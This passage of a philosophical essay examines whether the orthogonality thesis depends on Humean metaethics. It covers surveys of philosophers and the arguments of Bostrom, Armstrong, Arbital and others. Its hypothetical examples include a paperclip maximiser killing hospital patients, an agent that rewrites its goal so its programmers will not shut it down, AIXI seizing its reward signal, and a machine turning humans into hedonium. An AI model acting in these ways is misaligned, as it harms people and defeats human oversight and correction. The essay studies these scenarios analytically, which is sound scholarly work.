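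Different kinds of moral realist face this difficulty at different points. If an act's being wrong just consists in its causing needless suffering, a superintelligence could discover moral facts, since it can predict suffering as it predicts anything else. But it is much less obvious that discovering them must motivate it, and Brink, who thinks that moral facts are natural facts of this general kind, is an externalist. If moral facts instead exist over and above the natural ones and have authority over every agent, it is more plausible that comprehending them would move an agent, but less clear why skill at prediction would reveal them.

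Even if moral knowledge came with high intelligence, a paperclip maximiser might foresee this and avoid thinking about ethics. It could use a separate program for all its predictions of moral opinion and never consider whether the opinions were true. Such a machine might keep its goal, in which case the weak form of the orthogonality thesis would still hold. Arbital's strong form would be false, because the maximiser would have to keep itself ignorant of moral truths to keep wanting paperclips.

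### Müller and Cannon on two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that the usual warnings about superintelligence depend on an ambiguity. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk of human extinction.

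They think that the two premises are true only on different readings of "intelligence". The first premise requires general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and ethical reasoning is presumably one of those domains. The second premise requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals.

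Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, whereas the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous machine would have to think like the general. A chess computer that considers only moves on the board is no threat, but it becomes one if it starts to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's weaknesses and the possibility that someone will turn it off. If it can consider those things, they see no good reason why it wouldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worth pursuing.

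Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, including the thought that some things matter more than winning, but whether it accepts the thought should depend on whether the thought is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. On Häggström's subjectivist reading of words such as "better", nothing is better than winning, so a machine that reasons well rejects the thought. He recognises that this reply would fail if such words had an objective meaning that could motivate the machine, so he goes on to discuss the Tall Order.

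He also doubts that there is any intelligence beyond the instrumental kind, since every mental skill he can think of would serve some goal. The example of the general seems to support him. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she is still choosing means to an end. To show the ability that Müller and Cannon need, she would have to decide that winning the war was not worth it, without relying on anything else she cared about.

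Müller and Cannon point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. This shows that intelligent minds can do so, but the orthogonality thesis would be false only if every sufficiently intelligent mind had to. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would, but he expects it to revise the goal rarely, if ever, except in special situations such as a threat from another machine.

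Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals could not identify a better one. They complain that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is to say that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt that this is possible and ask whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous anyway. But the paperclip maximiser an externalist has in mind lacks only *moral* motivation, and would still be motivated to get steel for paperclips. They also say that this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That seems wrong, since a machine with perfect moral insight and the goal of making paperclips would be a striking example of what is possible under the thesis.

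Other philosophers build responsiveness to reasons into the definition of intelligence. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) hold that a machine that fails to do what there is good normative reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however efficient it is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to find out what people want and help them get it. Wright and Sparks object that people may want things that are pointless or bad.

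If every agent has a reason to spare the hospital, the orthogonality thesis is false on Wright and Sparks's definition. But if Bernard Williams is right that an agent's reasons depend on its existing motivations, the maximiser has no such reason and can count as intelligent even on that definition. Either way, the definition does not determine what engineers could build. Wright and Sparks recommend research into designing machines that respond to normative reasons, which would hardly be necessary if every capable machine already did. Müller and Cannon likewise accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage.

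### Whether a moral superintelligence would spare people

Even if the Tall Order is true, humanity might not be safe. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Bostrom discusses this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine that had to do what is right would have a strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are much less efficient than that, so the machine would use their matter too.

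Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and convert the rest of the accessible universe. Häggström points out that people could arrange this only if the full Tall Order were false. If it were true, designers could give a superintelligence only the correct values, and those might not exempt the Milky Way.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts this consequence, saying that if it is objectively good to kill us, then we should be killed. Müller and Cannon do not advocate human extinction, but they think there are some arguments that it would be the ethically best outcome, and they say it would then be odd to call it a "risk". Anyone who finds the Tall Order reassuring therefore has to assume both that a superintelligence would do what is right and that what is right is close to what people already think.

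Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order should lower our estimate of the danger, but not to zero. For example, someone who gives the Tall Order a one-in-four chance and thinks it would make a superintelligence completely safe should reduce her estimate by a quarter.

### How many philosophers hold the combination

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show how many philosophers support each part of this position. Of those who answered, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 69% cognitivism and 41% internalism.

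These totals imply only that between about 3% and 41% of respondents hold both views. The lower limit is 3% because the percentages for realism and internalism add up to 103. The upper limit is 41% because that is the share who accept internalism, and all of them might be realists. Both limits are approximate, because fewer people answered the question about internalism than the one about realism.

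Another forum post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis*, used the public answers of individual philosophers who took a definite side on realism, cognitivism and internalism in the 2009 PhilPapers survey. About 34% of them accepted all three. The post counts the other 66% as supporters of the orthogonality thesis, although some of them may reject it for other reasons, and Bostrom had not yet named it when they were surveyed. In the comments, the author agreed that the true figure could be between 50% and 80%.

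Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that externalism about moral motivation has since overtaken internalism in comparable departments. Between 2009 and 2020, support for internalism fell from 35% to 30%, while support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

The 34% figure probably overstates support for the Tall Order even among the philosophers in that sample. The survey included no question about whether enough intelligence guarantees moral knowledge, or whether moral motivation overrides every other motive. Some respondents who accepted internalism may also have been thinking only of humans.

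## What writers on AI risk say about their own commitments

Surveys of what philosophers believe about moral judgment don't establish which beliefs the orthogonality thesis requires. Most writers who rely on the thesis try to avoid the dispute about moral judgment. Some say they don't rely on the Humean theory or set moral realism aside, while others cite Hume only briefly. Their disclaimers need checking against their arguments, because a thesis can be neutral between theories even when the best argument for it isn't.

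### Bostrom's disclaimer

Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory of motivation but "does not presuppose it". He also allows for moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, since an intelligent agent might lack the faculty for understanding such facts. He is right that the thesis is consistent with the existence of such facts and with the Humean theory being false.

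Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly, saying that an intelligent search for the best plans can serve any goal. An anti-Humean can agree that a clever agent could plan for any goal on request, and still deny that it could hold any goal for its own sake once it knew enough. To answer this objection, Bostrom needs either the Humean theory or one of his three alternatives: overriding desires, missing beliefs or a mind too alien to have beliefs and desires. He says in his disclaimer that each alternative would be enough if it held, but he does not argue that any of them does.

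Bostrom also varies the strength of the thesis. In his official wording, nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is possible "in principle", and in a footnote he says that it is *logically* possible. A machine that runs forever without fuel is also logically possible, though no engineer can build one. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing what AI systems optimise for, states only the logical version, that a system of any intelligence could have catastrophic goals "without contradiction". Someone could accept that and still think that the laws of nature make every superintelligence kind. An argument about risk needs the combination to be possible for machines that could exist.

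### Armstrong's empirical question

Armstrong (2013) compares the thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but says it is narrower. He admits that it is related to moral realism but deliberately sets that literature aside. He says philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and no observation can settle their dispute, whereas he is asking a "mainly empirical question" about which motivations people could code into an AI. He also hopes that studying artificial agents will show which of them are susceptible to moral realist arguments. He notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently.

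Moral realism is an odd view to single out, because a realist such as Brink can accept everything Armstrong says. The threat to Armstrong's position comes from realism combined with a strong internalism. He concludes that nobody can rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. If superintelligence guarantees moral knowledge, that conclusion implies that the combination is false. Armstrong therefore can't stay neutral about the combination, even if he declines to discuss it.

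Some of his evidence is empirical. He lists scientists of very different character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and Philipp Lenard, whom he counts among the few who behaved in genuinely evil ways. He points out that humans have included saints, serial killers and self-cannibals. He argues that if even one person has had a certain goal, engineers who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal. Anti-Humeans have no special reason to object, since they know that serial killers exist.

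Armstrong, though, gets from human goals to paperclips by imagining an operation on a charity worker's mind that replaces her goal of saving lives with the goal of making paperclips. He admits that this is more speculative. It also assumes that her goal can be separated from her understanding. If her concern for the people she helps is partly a way of seeing them, as McDowell would say, a surgeon could not remove the concern without changing how she sees them.

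Another of his designs does not need the surgery. A simple routine checks whether the machine is making paperclips and threatens to erase the rest of the machine if it is not. The rest is intelligent and wants above all to survive, so it makes paperclips. But this intelligent part wants paperclips only as a means to survival, and an anti-Humean may add that moral beliefs could lead it to refuse, as some people do when threatened with death.

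### Arbital's weaker version of Hume

Arbital has the most explicit discussion of metaethics. It says that the thesis contradicts universalist moral internalism, but denies that the thesis implies moral relativism or gives any reason to favour making paperclips. Müller and Cannon miss this denial when they gloss the thesis as implying that "any goal is as good as any other", since a claim about which goals an agent could have implies nothing about how good those goals are.

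The page's unqualified claim that the thesis contradicts "moral internalism" is probably careless terminology rather than a mistake about the logic, because an unfinished note on the page defines moral internalism as the view that truly normative content must compel all possible minds, which is the same as the universalist view.

Arbital says that it needs only a much weaker version of Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", in which people can separate out questions of simple fact and answer them without any "ought". Arbital then describes a paperclip maximiser as built entirely out of such questions, about how many paperclips each policy would produce. The maximiser never considers value, so it doesn't disagree with anyone about what is valuable.

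This explains what the machine knows but not what it does. An economist could calculate which policy produces the most paperclips without carrying it out. For the machine to carry out the policy, something has to connect the answer to its actions, and a Humean would call that connection a desire. So besides the is–ought distinction, Arbital's argument requires at least one capable agent that acts on its answers about paperclips but not on its answers about what is right.

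### Later statements

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) appeal to Hume without qualification. They report his view that reason is the slave of passion and that no passion can be rationally derived. From this they infer that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) *will* use its intelligence to pursue its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. Bostrom's thesis is only that such an agent is possible, so it can't support a prediction about every AGI. Hume's doctrine covers all agents, so it would support the prediction if it is true, but Everitt, Lea and Hutter don't defend it.

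Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, qualify the thesis for reasons unrelated to morality. A paperclip maximiser that is weaker than its programmers may want to promise them good treatment, but they will expect it to break the promise once it is strong. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and lets them inspect the change. This serves its original goal, because the programmers would otherwise turn it off. Miller and colleagues conclude that the thesis fails in some environments, though they accept that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment.

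The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for the thesis by claiming that if one mind could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes when paid enough, there could be another mind with the same calculations "hooked right into the action system". That second mind might be far better than humans at calculating which action is most moral, and could ace an ethics exam, without its moral calculations affecting what it does.

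Yudkowsky and Soares thus describe their machine as an externalist would, saying that it can know what is right and not care, though they don't need to. Hare could say that its exam answers only report what people call right, and the machine would still make its cubes. They also include a dialogue between two birds whose species thinks it deeply correct to keep a prime number of stones in a nest. The wiser bird says that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that birds are born asking, and that aliens who pursue something else do not disagree with that answer. Gibbard would say that the aliens do disagree, because he counts a difference in plans as disagreement. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with either account.

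A footnote in the supplement comes close to Bernard Williams's account of reasons. It can make sense to tell a person that she values the wrong things, because she may already have higher-level preferences that the criticism appeals to. The cube maximiser has no such preferences, so Yudkowsky and Soares think that no argument of this kind could move it.

Recent philosophical papers on AI risk tend to state the thesis briefly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says that there is roughly "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals. He explains this as meaning that a system's skill at means-end reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will pursue human welfare or "the objective moral good". This explanation is weaker than the quoted phrase, because intelligence and good goals could have a common root, as Railton suggests, without one guaranteeing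 the other. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that writers on AI risk exploit gaps like this by defending the bare possibility of a hostile superintelligence and then reasoning as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated. The complaint fits Everitt and colleagues better than Tarsney, whose explanation says only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

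Two other papers draw on what language models understand about ethics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an exchange in which a model was told to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. The paper uses such evidence to doubt that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. This is a fair objection to stories in which a machine takes its orders too literally. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on dilemmas from science fiction, takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that ethics and common sense are independent of intelligence, and counts a model's grasp of the paperclip scenario as evidence against the thesis itself. That inference confuses understanding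 morality with caring about it, unless moral understanding always motivates, which is the internalist premise in dispute.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is unusual in asking directly what such claims presuppose, and it concludes that an AI could have its own ethics whether internalism or externalism is true. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take no position on metaethics in their replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*. They do say that at least one of them thinks sufficiently sophisticated systems, including current language models, literally have beliefs, desires and intentions.

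| Statement | What it says about metaethics | What it disclaims | What its argument needs anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2012) | The Humean theory would support the thesis | Presupposing the Humean theory, or denying that moral facts could motivate | The Humean theory or one of his three alternatives |
| Armstrong (2013) | The thesis is a narrower relative of Hume's view | Any position on moral realism | Capable designs whose moral beliefs would not change their goals |
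| Arbital | The thesis contradicts universalist moral internalism | Moral relativism, and any judgment in favour of paperclips | A capable agent that acts on answers about paperclips and not on answers about what is right |
| Everitt and colleagues (2018) | Hume held that no passion can be rationally derived | Nothing, in their discussion of the thesis | Hume's doctrine about all agents, for their prediction about AGI |
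| Miller and colleagues (2020) | Nothing, in stating the thesis | That the thesis holds in every environment | An agent that judges a new goal by its present one |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | A machine could work out what is right and not care | Any claim about which goals are easy to instil | A mind in which any calculation it can perform could steer its actions |
| Tarsney (2025) | Intelligence does not guarantee pursuit of an objective moral good | Nothing, in stating the thesis | Trained systems whose moral beliefs, if any, need not change their goals |
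| *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) | Nothing, in stating the thesis | Nothing, in stating the thesis | More than logical possibility, if the thesis is to apply to real machines |

### How expected-utility maximisers are Humean

Most of these arguments need the same thing, a capable agent whose moral beliefs leave its goals alone. The most direct way to show that one is possible is to describe how to build it. Armstrong starts from the standard model of a rational agent, which chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

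EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of an outcome s if the agent does a, U(s) is how much the agent values s, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can melt down a hospital, with a 90% chance of making a million paperclips and a 10% chance that the police stop it and it makes none. It can also buy steel and make 600,000 for certain. If U counts paperclips, melting the hospital has an expected utility of 900,000, so the machine melts it. If U counts surviving patients instead, and the probabilities and the rule stay the same, the machine buys steel. Melting the hospital would kill all 200 patients unless the police stopped it, so its expected utility is 20, compared with 200 for buying steel.

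If engineers give the machine its utility function as a separate part of the program, says Armstrong, the thesis is "trivially true" of such machines, because anyone could substitute another function. Moral beliefs do not change this:

1. Let W be the proposition that melting the hospital is wrong. The machine can divide every outcome s into a version in which W is true and a version in which W is false.
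2. Both versions contain the same number of paperclips, so both have the utility U(s).
3. Together they contribute P(s and W | a) × U(s) + P(s and not-W | a) × U(s), which equals P(s | a) × U(s).
4. So the probability of W drops out of the calculation.

The machine could go from 1% to 99% confidence that the act is wrong and still do it. The belief would affect its choice only if it had implications for paperclips, for instance because people resist wrong acts. This is a simple model of Humean psychology. Beliefs affect the machine's actions only by changing its estimates of how to achieve what U already ranks highly, and any probabilities can be combined with any utilities. The design also satisfies Sinhababu's stronger theory, because learning changes P but not U.

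The expected utility formula doesn't by itself make an agent Humean. The machine is Humean because of how its engineers built it. Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that engineers give to a machine from one that describes the preferences of an agent that works in some other way. Nagel's altruist, for example, comes to care about other people's pain by recognising it as a reason. If her preferences are coherent, an observer could describe her as maximising expected utility too. Decision theory also doesn't require the utility function to stay fixed. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while keeping its probabilities.

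An opponent might object that this kind of argument proves too much, since engineers could also try to build a machine that takes 2 + 2 to be 5. Arbital replies that no otherwise effective design can accept whatever answer to a sum its builders choose. Gibbard's contrast between arithmetical and moral mistakes supports this reply.

### AIXI

Armstrong's example of an extremely intelligent agent of this kind is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter set out in detail in 2005. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. It uses these programs to predict the results of its possible actions, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

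Everitt and colleagues describe AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible under Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Armstrong says that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI works with any reward signal it is given. On this definition, the most intelligent agent has no preferred goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter could have argued from AIXI, which Hutter invented, without appealing to Hume.

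However, a machine that maximises a reward signal is not quite a paperclip maximiser. If AIXI got a reward for each new paperclip, it would want the reward, and might get more of it by seizing control of the signal than by making paperclips. Arbital concedes that AIXI-tl, a computable version, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data. Miller and colleagues say that if a machine tampers with its own score, the score was its goal all along and people were mistaken about it. AIXI therefore shows that an ideal agent need not care about morality, but not that it could have any goal at all.

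### Humean about some agents or about all

These constructions suggest that the orthogonality thesis does not need the Humean theory to be true of all agents. The argument from construction requires only that, for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there could be an agent with both whose beliefs do not motivate it by themselves. Even if Nagel is right about every human being, W would still not motivate a machine that calculated expected paperclips.

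The weaker claim would be enough, because it already includes the range of goals that the orthogonality thesis is about. The possibility of one highly intelligent Humean agent would not be enough, because even if its beliefs could not give it new desires, some engineering obstacle might restrict the desires it could start with. Christiano worries about an obstacle of this kind, that only certain goals remain stable in powerful agents.

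Even the weaker claim is more than the thesis requires. A machine could want whatever it believes to be good, simply because it believes it, and firmly believe that only paperclips are good. Its psychology would be thoroughly anti-Humean. But if its skill at prediction and planning gave it no evidence against that belief, it could be extremely intelligent and still go on making paperclips. So the thesis could be true even if no possible agent were Humean, and Bostrom was right not to presuppose the Humean theory. The argument from construction, however, does require the theory to be true of the agents it constructs.

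### Whether such a system has goals

An anti-Humean may deny that the constructed system is an agent. She can argue that if beliefs about right and wrong necessarily motivate, then a number attached to W is not a moral belief, and a program that multiplies probabilities by utilities doesn't want anything.

Armstrong admits that it is very tricky to say what has goals, so he settles for an informal test. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. But a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also meets this test, since it always ends up at the bottom, and few people would say that it wants to be there. Armstrong's full definition of AI excludes the marble because it also requires an ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations, but it still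 doesn't require anything like caring.

Dung also works with a thin notion of goals, on which attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. He notes Patrick Butlin's argument that systems trained only by supervised learning, on examples with the correct outputs supplied, cannot have goals. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that an AGI need not be an agent that plans for a goal. If Butlin and Drexler are right, the orthogonality thesis would not apply to some very capable systems.

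Cappelen takes machine goals literally. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues mention a view, which one of them defends elsewhere, that a system's environment helps determine what its goals are about. If so, a machine trained entirely in a simulation might want simulated paperclips, whatever the label on its utility function. Engineers could not always change a goal by editing one line of a program, and would sometimes have to change the machine's surroundings as well. This would make goals harder to choose, but it wouldn't connect them to morality.

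The argument from construction is strong if "goal" is used in a thin sense, and it covers the behaviour that worries people. Showing that the thesis also holds for agents that have reasons and care about things requires a further argument.

### From an uncomputable ideal to a machine

AIXI can't be built because no computer could run its calculations, and Armstrong says that even computable approximations would take incredibly large resources. Everitt and colleagues add that probability theory assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Real agents have to decide what to think about. Heylighen objects that classical decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are independent, whereas organisms evolved to learn what they need to survive. If values help real agents choose what to think about, a model of an ideal agent with time to consider everything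 leaves out the stage where values matter.

Armstrong tries to get from the ideal to real machines with a thought experiment:

1. Imagine an agent like AIXI, with impossibly large resources and some goal G.
2. Give it the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G there.
3. It would design the machine that is best at achieving G.
4. So a highly intelligent machine with goal G could exist, even though its designer could not.

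The last step doesn't follow, because the best possible machine for a purpose may not be very good at it. Even the best possible perpetual motion machine stops, for example. If high intelligence were possible only with moral goals, the designer would have to settle for a stupid paperclip maximiser, or perhaps for a clever moral machine that the designer could trick into making paperclips. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that even such a designer would fail. An opponent can accept this because it follows from her view, but she then has to explain what would stop the designer.

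His argument about oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose a machine of merely human ability wants paperclips and can ask an oracle what each of its options would lead to. Together they plan as well as a superintelligence and pursue paperclips. The oracle supplies the probabilities in the expected-utility rule, and the weaker machine supplies the utilities. An opponent has to say that nobody could build an accurate oracle, that the oracle's own moral beliefs would lead it to lie or refuse, or that the combination is no more a single agent than a tyrant and his scientific adviser are. The last objection may be right, but the weaker machine could still use the oracle's answers to pursue paperclips.

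Arbital appeals to research on agents that can reason about themselves and keep their goals. By early 2017, researchers had described such agents for freely chosen utility functions, but the computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions considered. A proposition of size 10 could take about 2<sup>1024</sup> steps, a 309-digit number. Arbital says that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must claim that researchers could make these designs efficient for that goal but never for paperclips. Opponents would have to explain this strange asymmetry, but the lack of a known reason for it is weaker evidence for the orthogonality thesis than a design that runs.

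In the comments on the page, Christiano questions what such arguments establish, for reasons unrelated to moral insight. If an "arbitrarily powerful" agent can be a crude search with unlimited computing power, he sees little of interest for forecasting. If the agent must be about as efficient as any agent could be, he calls 99% confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy". Yudkowsky, who had given the 99% figure, proposes a lower standard, under which a paperclip maximiser need only be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano thinks that even if 50% efficiency were enough, the thesis would be "very likely" but 99% confidence would still be far too high.
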